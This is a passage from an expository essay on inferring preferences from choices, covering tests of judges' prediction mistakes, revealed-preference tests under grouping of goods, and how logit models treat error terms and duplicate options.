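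This is a good argument against a taste that applies only to money. It doesn't work against a broader taste for getting anything good on tails, which by the same algebra predicts the same fruit choices and also implies that she prefers oranges. The better reason to infer a false belief is that beliefs respond to information. If she stops betting on tails after studying a long record of coin flips, she was probably wrong about coins, because someone who enjoyed winning on tails would have no reason to stop.

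People can also be wrong about their own future tastes. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which long-time heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were deprived, although both groups faced the same future dose and circumstances. A modeler could treat the future dose as a different outcome depending on how the buyer felt when she paid for it. But that feeling will have passed by the time she takes the dose, so it's hard to see why she should value it differently.

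### Testing judges for mistakes

In New York City, judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court, so researchers can compare their decisions with statistical predictions of that risk. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) did this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* and found potentially large gains from following an algorithm. In one simulation, it cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without changing the jailing rate. But judges may have broader aims than the outcome an algorithm predicts, such as preventing violent crime in particular or avoiding racial inequities, a problem the researchers call omitted payoffs bias. A judge with other aims can appear to predict risk poorly even if her forecasts are excellent.

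In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) works out which assumptions would let us detect a judge's forecasting mistakes. In his model, a judge assigns one loss to releasing a defendant who then fails to appear, and another to detaining one who would have appeared. If the first loss is 3 and the second is 1, she should release anyone whose risk of failing to appear is below 25 percent, since at that risk the two expected losses are equal. A judge who assigns different losses may have a different threshold without making any mistake.

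Now suppose these costs can depend on every recorded characteristic of the defendant. A missed court date by a 30-year-old with two previous arrests is a different outcome from one by a 30-year-old with three, and the judge can have a separate threshold for each. Rambachan proves that under this assumption her choices are always consistent with accurate predictions, as long as the detained defendants of each type could have been at least as risky as the released ones. If she releases high-risk defendants and detains low-risk ones, she may mind missed court dates by the high-risk defendants less.

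An exclusion restriction makes the claim testable again. For example, the researcher may assume that a defendant's race and age can affect the judge's preferences, while everything else on record, including past arrests, affects only her estimate of the risk. She then applies the same risk threshold to all defendants of the same race and age. Suppose she released young white defendants with long records, who missed court 40 percent of the time, and detained young white defendants with clean records, who would have missed it at most 20 percent of the time. Her threshold would have to be both at least 40 percent and at most 20 percent, which is impossible. Rambachan calls this a misranking, and no preferences that depend only on race and age can explain it.

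Nobody knows how often detained defendants would have missed court, and without some limit on that figure, we can't rule out that the judge had perfect private information about each of them. Rambachan uses the court rota, which assigns judges almost at random, to set a limit. Suppose lenient judges release 90 percent of a certain type of defendant, and a fifth of those released miss court, which is 18 percent of the whole group. Even if every detained defendant would also have missed court, the rate for the whole group can't exceed 28 percent. If a stricter judge releases 60 percent of the same type and a sixth of them miss court, that is 10 percent of the group. The defendants she detained who would have missed court can then make up at most 18 percent of the group. Since she detained 40 percent of the group, at most 45 percent of those she detained would have missed court.

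### How many judges fail?

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013. Each heard at least 5,000, and together they heard 243,118. He tried four exclusion restrictions, allowing the judges' preferences to depend on no defendant characteristics, on race, on race and age (over 25 or not), or on race and whether the charge was a felony. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) repeated the tests with other definitions of the outcome the judges were trying to avoid. The table gives the share of judges who failed each test, after a correction for the number of judges tested.

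| Characteristics that may affect the judge's costs | Missed court date | Missed court date or new arrest, as one outcome | Missed court date, non-violent arrest and violent arrest, as separate outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 76% | 24% |
| Race | 24% | 72% | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% | 64% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 32% | 92% | 32% |

Rambachan's main result, that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, comes from the lowest figure for missed court dates, which is five of the 25 judges. Without the correction, 48 to 56 percent fail the test. The 20 percent figure is a minimum because a judge can mispredict risk without causing a misranking large enough for the test to detect.

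The share of judges who fail rises from 24 to 32 percent when costs may depend on the felony charge as well as race. This is more likely to reflect a change in what the test could detect than a change in how well the judges' choices fit. With perfect data the share couldn't rise, because any choices that fit costs depending on race alone also fit costs depending on race and charge. But the recorded characteristics define 134,062 types of defendant, with about four cases per type, so Rambachan had to merge types into ten bands of predicted risk, which he drew separately for each set of permitted characteristics. Merging types in this way can hide misrankings but can't create them, apart from sampling error, and different bands hide different misrankings.

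The largest misrankings all involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and most involved Black defendants. Where the estimates were informative, the judges acted as if the riskiest and safest defendants differed less than they really did.

### Mistaken predictions or a missing value?

The test jointly checks two assumptions, that the judge predicts accurately and that her preferences depend only on the permitted characteristics. If she fails, at least one assumption is false, but the result doesn't show which. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which judges may learn about in court but which aren't in the data. Suppose parents of small children are more likely to miss a hearing, and a judge thinks it is worse to detain them. She might release risky parents, detain safer defendants without children, and fail the test even though her predictions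 are accurate. The same can happen with recorded characteristics such as sex or criminal record, which none of the four restrictions allowed to affect the judge's preferences directly.

Rambachan suggests justifying an exclusion restriction by following earlier studies, appealing to legal or social norms about what should matter to a judge, or reporting how the result changes under different restrictions. If the restriction rests on legal norms and a judge cares about a characteristic the law forbids her to consider, the test may count her preference as a prediction mistake. Varying the restriction is more informative. The result holds under all four versions, which helps, but these cover only a few of the things a judge might care about.

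The definition of the outcome matters much more than the four restrictions. When Rambachan and Ludwig merged missed court dates and new arrests into one outcome, 64 to 92 percent of judges failed. When they separated missed court dates, non-violent arrests and violent arrests, and let each have its own weight, 20 to 32 percent failed. We would expect this drop if many judges care about these outcomes to different degrees, although the tests may also differ in how easily they detect misrankings.

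Rambachan also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed. Replacing them only for defendants with very high or very low predicted risk did at least as well as the judges, and up to 20 percent better in some versions, on a measure that combined missed court dates with the detention rate. Replacing them for all defendants did worse than the judges in some versions. If the judges who failed were trying to keep parents at home, the algorithm could detain more parents and still score better, because the measure doesn't include the effect on families.

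## What can purchase data show when goods are grouped into categories?

A shop can record the same customer's purchases through dozens of price changes, whereas a court record holds one decision about each defendant. Economists use shop records to check whether a customer's purchases fit a single utility function. They don't need to know her motives, but they have to decide what counts as one good. A supermarket stocks thousands of products and a customer buys few of them in any month, so researchers usually group products into categories such as "meat" or "snacks". This grouping can make her purchases look inconsistent even when they fit a single utility function.

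### The test

The buyer's menu is every bundle of goods she could have afforded. If she buys bundle A when bundle B would have cost no more, A is directly revealed preferred to B. If B would have cost less, the preference is strict, because she could have bought B and had money left for something else.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids one kind of cycle in a consumer's choices. If A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain of comparisons, then A can't have been cheaper than B when she bought B.

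Anyone who maximizes a utility function in which more is always better satisfies GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967 by showing that if a finite record of prices and purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function rationalizes it. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) adds that this function can always be concave, meaning roughly that further units of a good add less and less, so a finite set of purchases at fixed prices can't show that a utility maximizer's tastes lack this property.

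Afriat's construction is short. Write p_i for the prices on occasion i and x_i for the bundle she bought, so that p_i·x is what a bundle x would have cost her. If the record satisfies GARP, there are numbers U_i and positive numbers λ_i such that, for every pair of occasions,

U_j ≤ U_i + λ_i p_i·(x_j − x_i).

Let the utility of any bundle x be the smallest of the values U_i + λ_i p_i·(x − x_i) across all occasions i. The bundle she bought on occasion i has utility U_i. Any bundle that would have cost no more on that occasion has utility at most U_i, so she chose the best bundle she could afford.

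### Bread, cake and coal

Suppose a buyer spends 10 in each of two periods. In period 1, bread costs 1, cake 4 and coal 2, and she buys 2 bread and 4 coal. In period 2, bread costs 2, cake 2 and coal 1, and she buys 4 cake and 2 coal.

Her period 2 bundle would have cost 4 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 20 in period 1, twice her budget, so her choice in period 1 doesn't show how she ranks the two bundles. Her period 1 bundle would have cost 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8 in period 2, less than she spent, so the cake bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the bread bundle. Her choices reveal no preference in the other direction, so the record satisfies GARP. One utility function that fits gives her 1 for each loaf, 4 for each cake and 2 for each unit of coal. In period 1 every good then yields 1 unit of utility per unit of money, so no bundle costing 10 could give her more utility than the one she bought. In period 2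 cake and coal both yield 2 per unit of money and bread yields only 0.5, which fits her buying no bread.

If we merge bread and cake into "food", count items, and price food at the average she paid per item, then she bought 2 items of food at a price of 1 in period 1, and 4 items at a price of 2 in period 2.

| Cost of the bundle | At period 1 prices | At period 2 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 purchases, full data | 10 | 8 |
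| Period 2 purchases, full data | 20 | 10 |
| Period 1 purchases, merged | 10 | 8 |
| Period 2 purchases, merged | 8 | 10 |

Merging changes only the cost of the period 2 bundle at period 1 prices, which falls from 20 to 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. In each period, she now seems to have turned down a cheaper bundle that she chose in the other period, which violates GARP. She bought no cake in period 1, so the average price of her food was the price of bread, and the merged calculation wrongly prices the four cakes at 1 each when the shop was charging 4.

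Merging goods into one category can also hide a real inconsistency. Suppose a shopper buys 2 bread and 4 cake when bread costs 1 and cake costs 2, then 4 bread and 2 cake when the prices are reversed. Both times she spends 10 and could have had the other bundle for 8. If bread and cake are both recorded as food, each purchase appears as 6 units for 10, and the inconsistency is no longer visible.

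### How splitting drains the test

A finer description usually includes details nobody recorded, such as the ripeness of the fruit or the stock in the cupboard. The recorded goods are then only some of the goods the buyer cares about. Varian (1988), in *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, worked out how much of the revealed preference test still applies in that case.

Suppose a buyer's only food is potatoes, and her potatoes and coal have the same prices and quantities as food and coal in the merged data. Her recorded purchases are inconsistent. But suppose she also bought one bottle of wine in period 1 and two in period 2, at unrecorded prices. If a bottle cost 3 in period 1, she spent 10 + 3 = 13 in that period, and the period 2 bundle would have cost 8 + 6 = 14 at period 1 prices. She couldn't have afforded it, so the inconsistency disappears.

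If she had bought one bottle in both periods, no wine price could have made her choices consistent with utility maximization, because the wine would have added the same amount to the cost of both bundles. Varian proved more generally that when the observer knows the quantities of the omitted good but not its prices, utility maximization requires only that GARP hold among observations with the same quantity of that good. If the quantity is different in every observation, any purchases can be rationalized.

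Nothing remains testable when the observer knows the omitted good's prices but not its quantities, or knows neither. Varian's proof of the result about missing quantities contained an error, which van Bruggen (2016) corrected in *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*. The corrected proof supposes that the buyer took so much more of the omitted good each time that she could never have afforded a later bundle at an earlier date. Revealed preferences then run only from later bundles to earlier ones, so they can't form a cycle.

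These constructions work by letting spending on the omitted good outweigh everything else, so a limit on that spending makes the test informative again. The wine has to cost more than 2 in period 1, or more than a sixth of her spending. If we know that she spends less than that on wine, her choices are inconsistent after all. Varian suggests measuring how serious a record's violations are by the smallest amount of omitted spending that would remove them. An economist who suspects that people choosing insurance plans care about something missing from the model could likewise ask how much it would have to matter to explain their choices.

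The omitted good can also stand for a circumstance that affects tastes, such as household size. GARP then applies only among periods when the circumstance was the same. For the canteen customer whose taste for soup depended on the weather, recording each day as "cold" or "warm" would leave many comparisons to check. Recording the temperature to a hundredth of a degree and letting tastes vary freely with it might leave none.

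If bread in March and bread in April count as different goods, no purchases can fail the test, as with the canteen's soup, because a shopper's whole history becomes one bundle that she bought once. Varian notes that planned future consumption would normally enter a person's utility, and that observers rarely see it. Testing monthly receipts therefore requires assuming that her tastes stay constant and that the groceries she wants this month don't depend on what she bought last month. A shopper who stocks up during a sale violates the second assumption without making a mistake.

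### When merging is harmless

The economist John Hicks identified one case in which several goods can safely be treated as one, called a composite commodity, which is when their prices always rise and fall in the same proportion. If a cake always costs four times as much as a loaf of bread, for example, we can measure food in loaves, counting each cake as four, and use the price of a loaf as the price of food. Every bundle then costs the same in the merged data as in the full data. GARP depends only on these costs, so merging can't create or hide a violation.

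The unit of measurement matters even when Hicks's condition holds. If the price of bread in period 2 of the original example were 0.5 instead of 2, cake would cost four times as much as bread in both periods. The buyer's purchases would still cost 10 and still be consistent. But counting items and using the average price paid would give the same merged figures as before, and so the same false violation. Measuring food in loaf-equivalents removes the violation, because she then bought 2 units of food at a price of 1 in period 1 and 16 units at 0.5 in period 2.

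Relative prices in shops change constantly, so applied work usually assumes instead that tastes are separable. A group of goods is separable if the buyer's ranking of bundles within the group doesn't depend on what else she has. If food is separable, her utility has the form V(v(food), everything else), where v is a utility function for food alone. Food isn't separable if, for example, she prefers soup to ice cream only when she is short of coal.

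If food is separable, the buyer's food purchases must satisfy GARP on their own, whatever else she buys. Merging all food into one good also requires the right measure of quantity. (If v doubles whenever she doubles every food in the bundle, v itself is a suitable measure.) The utility function that fitted the original bread and cake data was separable, yet counting items still produced a false violation. Counting each cake as four loaves would have avoided it, but only because that utility function values a cake at four loaves. Unless Hicks's condition holds, the modeler can't get this rate of exchange from prices, and so has to know something about the buyer's tastes before using the merged data to infer them.

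In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum describe their test as a joint test of rationality and separability. This is more accurate than Varian's conclusion that the usual consistency tests are really tests of separability. His conclusion seems slightly too strong, since a shopper can also fail these tests because she is inconsistent.

Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018), in *Revealed Price Preference*, offer a different test for data that cover only some goods. They assume that the shopper weighs the goods she buys against the money she spends, and they look for contradictions in her preferences between sets of prices. Suppose she buys 2 units of good Y and no X when X costs 1 and Y costs 2. Later, she buys 3 units of X and 1 of Y when X costs 2 and Y costs 1. These purchases satisfy GARP. But her first purchase would have cost 2 instead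 of 4 at the later prices, and her later purchase would have cost 5 instead of 7 at the earlier prices, so each set of prices appears better than the other. The test requires the value of unspent money to stay stable, which is plausible if the prices of other goods don't change much.

### Could a random shopper pass?

Passing GARP means little if almost anyone would pass. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the test's power as the probability that a shopper choosing at random from the same budgets would fail it. With two budgets, the power is zero when everything affordable under one is also affordable under the other, as can happen when income rises sharply and prices barely move.

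For the merged food and coal budgets, suppose the shopper is equally likely to spend any share of her budget of 10 on food. Her period 1 bundle is affordable in period 2 only if she spends at most a third of her budget on food, and her period 2 bundle is affordable in period 1 only if she spends at least two thirds on food. Each condition has a probability of 1/3, so the power is 1/9, or about 11 percent. If bread and cake are separate and every division of the budget among the three goods is equally likely, the same conditions apply to the share spent on bread. Their probabilities are then 5/9 and 1/9, so the power falls to 5/81, or about 6 percent.

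Dean and Martin (2011), in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, show how much the choice of categories can matter with real shoppers. They tracked the packaged food and drink bought by 977 Denver-area households over 24 months and sorted it into either three categories (beverages, meals and snacks) or 38. To measure how serious a household's violations were, they weighted each comparison by the money the shopper would have saved by taking the other bundle. They then found the set of comparisons with the smallest total weight that could be removed to leave no cycles. In the merged bread and cake example, that total is 2 out of 20, or 10 percent of spending.

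| | 3 categories | 38 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Households with no violations | 31% | 25% |
| Cost of violations, real households | 0.16% of spending | 0.18% |
| Cost of violations, every division of the budget equally likely | 0.45% | 0.01% |
| Cost of violations, budget shares drawn from those of real households | 0.68% | 0.45% |

Using 38 categories instead of three raised the share of households with violations from 69 to 75 percent. This doesn't contradict Varian, because the 38 categories recurred every month and had known prices, and splitting categories can expose inconsistencies that merging had hidden. The comparison with random shoppers changed much more, as real households looked more consistent than random ones with three categories but less consistent with 38.

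That reversal is probably an artifact of the benchmark. The random shoppers bought a little of everything, whereas real households bought from only 8.2 of the 38 categories in an average month. When Dean and Martin instead drew the random shoppers' budget shares from those of real households, the real households again looked more consistent than the random shoppers under both sets of categories.

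Echenique and colleagues found an even wider gap using food brands as categories. Of 494 households in a large Midwestern city, 396 violated GARP over two years, but only three or four would have done so by choosing at random. The researchers attribute the gap to the index, because random behavior is only one of many ways to be irrational and can look almost rational. The violations were also not good evidence of irrationality, because they lacked full information on coupons, and price errors about as large as the usual coupon discount could account for every violation. Even when the researchers assumed errors a fifth as large, their test rejected consistency for only about 5 percent of the violations, though it tends to miss real ones.

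### Meat and vegetables in southern China

Recent scanner data have more power, but merging goods into categories is still open to the objection from the bread and cake example. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 1,055 frequent customers of a supermarket chain over 24 months. They added up the kilograms of meat and of vegetables each customer bought, and priced each category at the average shelf price of that customer's purchases. Only 15.5 percent of the customers had no violations.

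When a customer switches from cheap pork to expensive beef, the "price of meat" calculated from her purchases rises, even if no shelf price has changed. Some of the other 84.5 percent may therefore be fully consistent. Dean and Martin avoided this problem by using the same price index for every household, although they warn that grouping goods can still create violations that weren't in the original data. A common index also misses the differences in what shoppers pay across places and stores, as *Price Heterogeneity* (2022) points out.

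Most of the violations in China were small. Chen and colleagues measured them with Afriat's efficiency index, which is 1 for a record that satisfies GARP. For any other record, we calculate what the buyer could have afforded with smaller budgets, and the index is the fraction to which we must shrink her budgets to remove every violation. The merged bread and cake record scores 0.8, because each rejected bundle cost 8 out of a budget of 10. The Chinese customers averaged 0.946, while only 6.2 percent of simulated random shoppers scored above 0.9.

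The choice of categories also affected how many customers' records scored better than random ones. The researchers took a second sample of 822 customers, shuffled each person's budget shares among the months, and checked whether the real record scored higher than at least 95 percent of the shuffled ones. This was true for 20.9 percent of customers when the categories were meat and vegetables, but for only 9.3 percent of the same sample when they were vegetables and fruit.

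They also tested whether tastes changed with the seasons. Splitting the year always makes consistency easier, because it leaves fewer purchases to compare, so they used random splits of the same size as a benchmark. Combining spring with fall lowered the efficiency index by an average of 0.012, against 0.009 for the random splits. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and splitting working days from days off had no detectable effect. In spring customers leaned towards vegetables, which the researchers suggest could be because most vegetables are freshest then or because people resolve to eat better after the Chinese New Year. We can't tell from the receipts whether the shoppers had changed or the vegetables were fresher, which would make them a different good.

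## In models of discrete choice, is the error term a mistake or an unseen preference?

A person usually buys one car at a time, rents one flat and takes one route to work. Economists study such all-or-nothing decisions with discrete choice models, which use an error term to cover everything that the analyst hasn't recorded. The error term may stand for features the chooser cares about, in which case it is part of her preferences. But if it stands for mistakes, anyone who serves her by copying her choices will copy those mistakes too.

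### The random utility model

In a random utility model, the chooser's utility from option i is

U_i = V_i + ε_i,

where the analyst calculates V_i from recorded features such as price and travel time, and ε_i is the error term. The chooser takes the option with the highest total. The analyst doesn't know the errors but assumes a probability distribution for them, which gives a probability for each choice.

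The logit rule follows if the errors are independent and each has an extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, in which the probability that ε is below t is exp(−e^(−t)). To see why, suppose ε_i equals t. Option j then loses to option i if ε_j is below t + V_i − V_j, which has probability exp(−e^(−t) e^(V_j − V_i)). Multiplying these probabilities for all of i's rivals and averaging over t gives

P_i = 1 / Σ exp(V_j − V_i) = exp(V_i) / Σ exp(V_j),

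where the sums run over every option, including i. This is the logit rule from the first section with σ set to 1.

### Two readings of one equation

In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, the economist Daniel McFadden uses the error term, ε, to summarize the features of a home that the analyst doesn't observe. A family that pays more for a smaller house may like its garden. If the analyst adds gardens to the data, their value is counted in V, the observed part of utility, instead of ε. On this reading, a complete description of every home would leave no error term, and every choice would show a preference.

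*Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) uses the same Gumbel distribution but treats ε as the gap between a person's answer and her true preference. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024), on choices between lotteries, likewise treats random utility models as accounts of how mistakes arise. On this reading, no description of the options would remove the error, because the error is in the person's answer.

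The two readings can lead to opposite advice. Suppose V is 1 for driving and 0 for taking the bus, so that 73 percent of commuters drive. If ε is an unseen preference, the other 27 percent are better off on the bus, perhaps because they live near a stop. McFadden shows that the average utility of the chosen option is then ln Σ exp(V_i), plus a constant of about 0.58 that the table leaves out. If ε is a slip, everyone would be better off driving, and the average utility is the average V of the chosen options.

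| What ε stands for | Average utility with car and bus | With car only | Effect of withdrawing the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen preference | 1.31 | 1.00 | −0.31 |
| Mistake | 0.73 | 1.00 | +0.27 |

Both rows predict the same 73 percent, so a transport planner can't decide from the shares whether to keep the bus. The same ambiguity arises when someone buys an expensive insurance plan.

Following the same people over time helps a little to distinguish mistakes from unseen preferences. If the same 27 percent take the bus every day, independent daily slips are a poor explanation, though a lasting false belief about journey times could still fit. If everyone takes the bus about one day in four, slips are a more plausible explanation, but so are changing circumstances such as rain and errands.

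Choices from several menus can also help distinguish mistakes from unseen preferences. Suppose 90 percent of people choose A over B and 90 percent choose B over C, but only 70 percent choose A over C. If everyone chose by a fixed private ranking, at least 80 percent would have to rank A above B and B above C, so at least 80 percent would choose A over C. Mistakes could explain the lower figure if A and C are especially hard to compare. Now suppose a third of people rank the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds will choose A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A. Varied tastes can produce this cycle, but a single utility function with mistakes can't if people pick the better option more often than not. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) compares random utility with several models that add noise to a single utility function, and neither family contains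 the other. The logit rule belongs to both, so this test can't distinguish the two explanations when the data follow that rule.

### Noise or weak preference?

Since choices reveal only V/σ, where σ now measures the spread of the errors, large errors look the same as weak preferences. Suppose each extra minute of travel lowers commuters' estimated utility by 0.10 and each extra dollar by 0.50 in one city, while the figures are 0.05 and 0.25 in another. Commuters in the second city may care half as much about time and money. Or they may care just as much, but choose more carelessly or face unrecorded factors, such as crowding and safety, that vary twice as much. Choice Modelling Academy's *The multinomial logit model* (2025), a set of teaching slides, warns against comparing coefficients across data sets for this reason. Comparing the ratio of the two coefficients is safer because σ cancels,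 and here the ratio implies that commuters in both cities would pay 20 cents to save a minute.

A finer description therefore also affects the estimates for features that were already recorded. If the analyst starts recording crowding, less variation remains in the error term, so σ falls and the estimated coefficients on time and money usually grow in magnitude, even though nobody's feelings about time or money have changed.

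Some researchers have tried to separate people who care less about every recorded attribute from people whose choices are noisier. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, argue that this can't be done. In one of their examples, people choosing appliances who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing, and the two coefficients have a correlation of 0.3. Part of this correlation could come from differences in noise, which make both coefficients large for some people and small for others. Part could come from people who like any good deal, while people who hate borrowing but love rebates would lower the correlation. Researchers can estimate only the combined correlation from the data, not how much each source contributes.

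### Red bus, blue bus

In *Nested logit models*, Bierlaire works through the best-known problem with the logit rule. Commuters can drive or take a red bus, both equally fast, and half choose each. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its color. All three options have the same V, so the logit rule gives each a third of the commuters. It therefore predicts that one commuter in six will switch from driving to taking the bus just because buses now come in two colors.

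This happens because, under the logit rule, the ratio between two options' shares doesn't depend on what else is available, a property called independence from irrelevant alternatives. Driving and the red bus had equal shares before the blue bus was added, so their shares must stay equal. The property comes from assuming that the errors are independent. If ε stands for unseen features, independence means that a commuter who dislikes something about the red bus may well be happy on the blue one. That makes no sense when the buses are identical, because anyone who hates crowds or diesel fumes will hate both.

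If ε represents mistakes, the prediction is more plausible. Some commuters might tap a button on a ticket app without looking, and a third button would then get its share of those taps.

The problem also runs in reverse, from shares to values. Suppose the analyst observes that half of commuters drive, a quarter take the red bus and a quarter take the blue bus. With three categories, she infers that driving beats either bus by ln(0.50/0.25) = ln 2, or about 0.69. If she merges the buses, she gets ln(0.50/0.50) = 0, so commuters are indifferent. If each dollar of cost lowers utility by 0.25, the first analysis implies that they would pay $2.77 more to go by car, and the second implies that they would pay nothing. With ten colors of bus sharing the same half of the commuters, the apparent premium for driving would be $9.21. (A list of a robot's possible paths can contain near duplicates with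 the same effect.)

Both analyses fit the shares perfectly. The three-category version would be correct if the buses differed in ways that mattered to people. *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1981) uses the same shares in a numerical example with three distinct options and a true difference of ln 2. The bus company could find out which analysis is right by withdrawing the blue bus. The share of drivers would rise to two thirds if the buses were distinct options and stay at half if they were duplicates. Hausman and McFadden turned this idea into a statistical test. The analyst estimates the model on the full list of options, estimates it again without some of them, and checks whether the estimates change.

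### Nested logit and the clothes dryers

The nested logit model lets the analyst treat options as partial duplicates. She groups similar options into a nest and gives the nest a parameter λ between 0 and 1, which is lower when the options' errors are more alike. The nest competes with other options as if it had utility

λ ln Σ exp(V_j/λ),

where the sum runs over the options inside it. For two buses with the same V, this comes to V + λ ln 2. If V is also the same for the car, the car's share is a third when λ is 1, about 41 percent when λ is 0.5, and close to half when λ is near 0. Splitting and merging are therefore the two ends of a scale, and the analyst can let the data choose a point between them. She needs more than one menu, or options whose features vary. The shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter fit any λ, with a premium for driving of λ ln 2.

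Hausman and McFadden tried this on 1,408 American households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. They estimated how much more a household would pay for a dryer that saved a dollar a year in running costs over an assumed life of eight years. A plain logit with three options gave about 81 cents, which implies a discount rate of 120 percent a year. At that rate, a dollar next year is worth about 45 cents today, and the researchers thought the rate "decidedly too high". When they dropped the households without a dryer, the estimate rose to about $2.25 and the discount rate fell to 40 percent. A nested logit with electric and gas dryers in one nest gave $1.37 and 72 percent.

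So the same households looked extremely short-sighted or only rather impatient, depending on how the model treated two kinds of dryer. The estimated λ was 0.36, which suggests the dryers were closer to duplicates than to independent options. The 72 percent figure is still doubtful, because the data recorded which dryers people had, but not when they bought them or what they expected to pay at the time, and landlords may have made some of the choices.

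The analyst also has to decide which options to nest together. When Hausman and McFadden deliberately nested gas dryers with having no dryer, they estimated λ at 0.41, again far below 1. That model fitted much worse, but an analyst looking only at λ wouldn't have seen the mistake.

### How many options are in a category?

Someone choosing a neighborhood is choosing among homes, and a neighborhood with more homes is more likely to contain the one she wants. If all N homes in a neighborhood have the same V, the nested logit formula gives the neighborhood a utility of V + λ ln N. Analysts call ln N the size term. Its coefficient, λ, should be 1 if the homes have independent errors and 0 if they are duplicates. In a study of Washington, D.C., reported by McFadden, Steven Lerman estimated the coefficient at 0.492, with a standard error of 0.094. Doubling the number of homes therefore raised the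 odds of choosing a neighborhood by about 41 percent. An analyst who left out the size term could mistake this effect for a taste for large neighborhoods.

Variety matters too, because people pick the best home they can find rather than an average one. Suppose half the homes in a neighborhood have a V one unit above the average and half have a V one unit below. Under plain logit, the neighborhood attracts as many people as one with the same number of identical homes whose V is 0.43 higher than that average. An analyst who describes each neighborhood by its average home will miss this effect.

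Many analysts also give each option an alternative-specific constant, which captures the average effect of everything they haven't recorded about it. With a full set of these constants, a logit model reproduces the overall shares exactly. In the bus example, the constant for driving would be 0.69 with three categories and 0 with two, so it partly reflects how many colors of bus the analyst listed. McFadden likewise notes that a neighborhood's constant partly reflects how many homes it contains. The constant therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much people like the neighborhood, and it will mislead a planner predicting what happens after a developer adds a thousand homes.

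Even the right size term may not correct for a category whose contents change from menu to menu. Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2025), in *Random Utility with Aggregation*, study categories such as "every breakfast except the listed cereals". Suppose cereal X has utility 1 and cereal Y has utility 0.5. Shops in rich areas sell X, and the other breakfasts there have utility 1. Shops in poor areas sell Y, and the other breakfasts there have utility 0. X then gets 50 percent of its market and Y gets 62 percent of its own. An analyst who treats "other breakfast" as one option with one utility will conclude that people prefer Y to X. Liao and colleagues found reversals like this in simulations, and they prove that merging options into a category is safe if the mix inside it doesn't vary with the menu, or if everyone ranks the things inside it together, with no listed option in between. An analyst might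 check the first condition from shop records, but the second depends on the tastes she is trying to infer.

### Mixed logit and universal logit

In a mixed logit model, the coefficients vary from person to person, and the predicted share for each option is an average over the population. Suppose half of commuters value any bus at 4 more than driving and half value it at 4 less. With one bus, half of them drive. With an identical second bus, 49 percent still drive, because the second bus mostly draws riders from the first. The model represents a dislike of buses as part of people's tastes rather than the error term, so it can affect both buses at once.

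Hess and Train cite a proof that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as the analyst likes. This is useful for prediction, but it means the model's form rules out very little. The analyst restricts the model by choosing which coefficients vary and how.

The universal logit, also called the mother logit, goes further by letting each option's utility depend on everything else on the menu. As with menu labels, almost any pattern then fits, because the analyst can set each option's utility on each menu to the logarithm of its share there. For the buses, the analyst can set the utility of driving to 0 and that of the red bus to 0 when it is the only bus, then lower the utility of each bus to −0.69 when both are running. Taken literally, this means that the red bus becomes less desirable when a blue bus is also running. Hausman and McFadden thought it hard to give the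 universal logit any economic interpretation except as a flexible approximation.

*Approximate Generalized Extreme Value Models of Discrete Choice* (Small, 1988) adds variables to an option's utility that depend on the other options, such as the average cost of similar ones. If plain logit is right, their coefficients should be close to zero. A large coefficient shows that something is wrong with the model, but it doesn't show that people care about the menu. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) explains how the menu can seem to affect choices when it doesn't. Suppose cat people choose a cat nine times in ten and dog people choose a dog nine times in ten, whether or not fish are available. If a shelter offers cat people only cats and dogs but offers dog people fish as well, the share choosing dogs will be 10 percent without fish and 90 percent with them. An analyst who doesn't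 know who saw which menu could conclude that offering fish makes people more likely to choose a dog. The paper found evidence of this kind of confounding in two transport data sets that researchers often use to test choice models.

### What is a cent a mile worth?

*Aggregation Biases in Discrete Choice Models* (Wong, Brownstone and Bunch, 2018) shows how much these decisions can matter in practice. It studied 10,500 American households that had bought a new 2008 car or truck. The market offered 1,120 versions, but the survey recorded only enough detail to sort the purchases into 235 classes, such as "Honda Civic". Versions within a class could differ in price, engine and fuel use. The paper used three methods to estimate how much households would pay to cut fuel costs by one cent a mile. The first gave each class the average features of its versions. The second, McFadden's method, added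 terms for the number and variety of versions. The third kept all 1,120 vehicles in the model and added up the probabilities of the versions in each class.

They also simulated 10,000 households choosing among 98 versions of six models or buying nothing. In the simulation they knew the true value, which was $670 for high-income households. The estimates from real purchases are for households earning under $75,000.

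| Method | Simulated choices (true value $670) | Real purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Average features of each class | $2,030 | $3,998 |
| McFadden's size and variety terms | $660 | $6,503 |
| Sum of the versions' probabilities | $670 | $5,449 |

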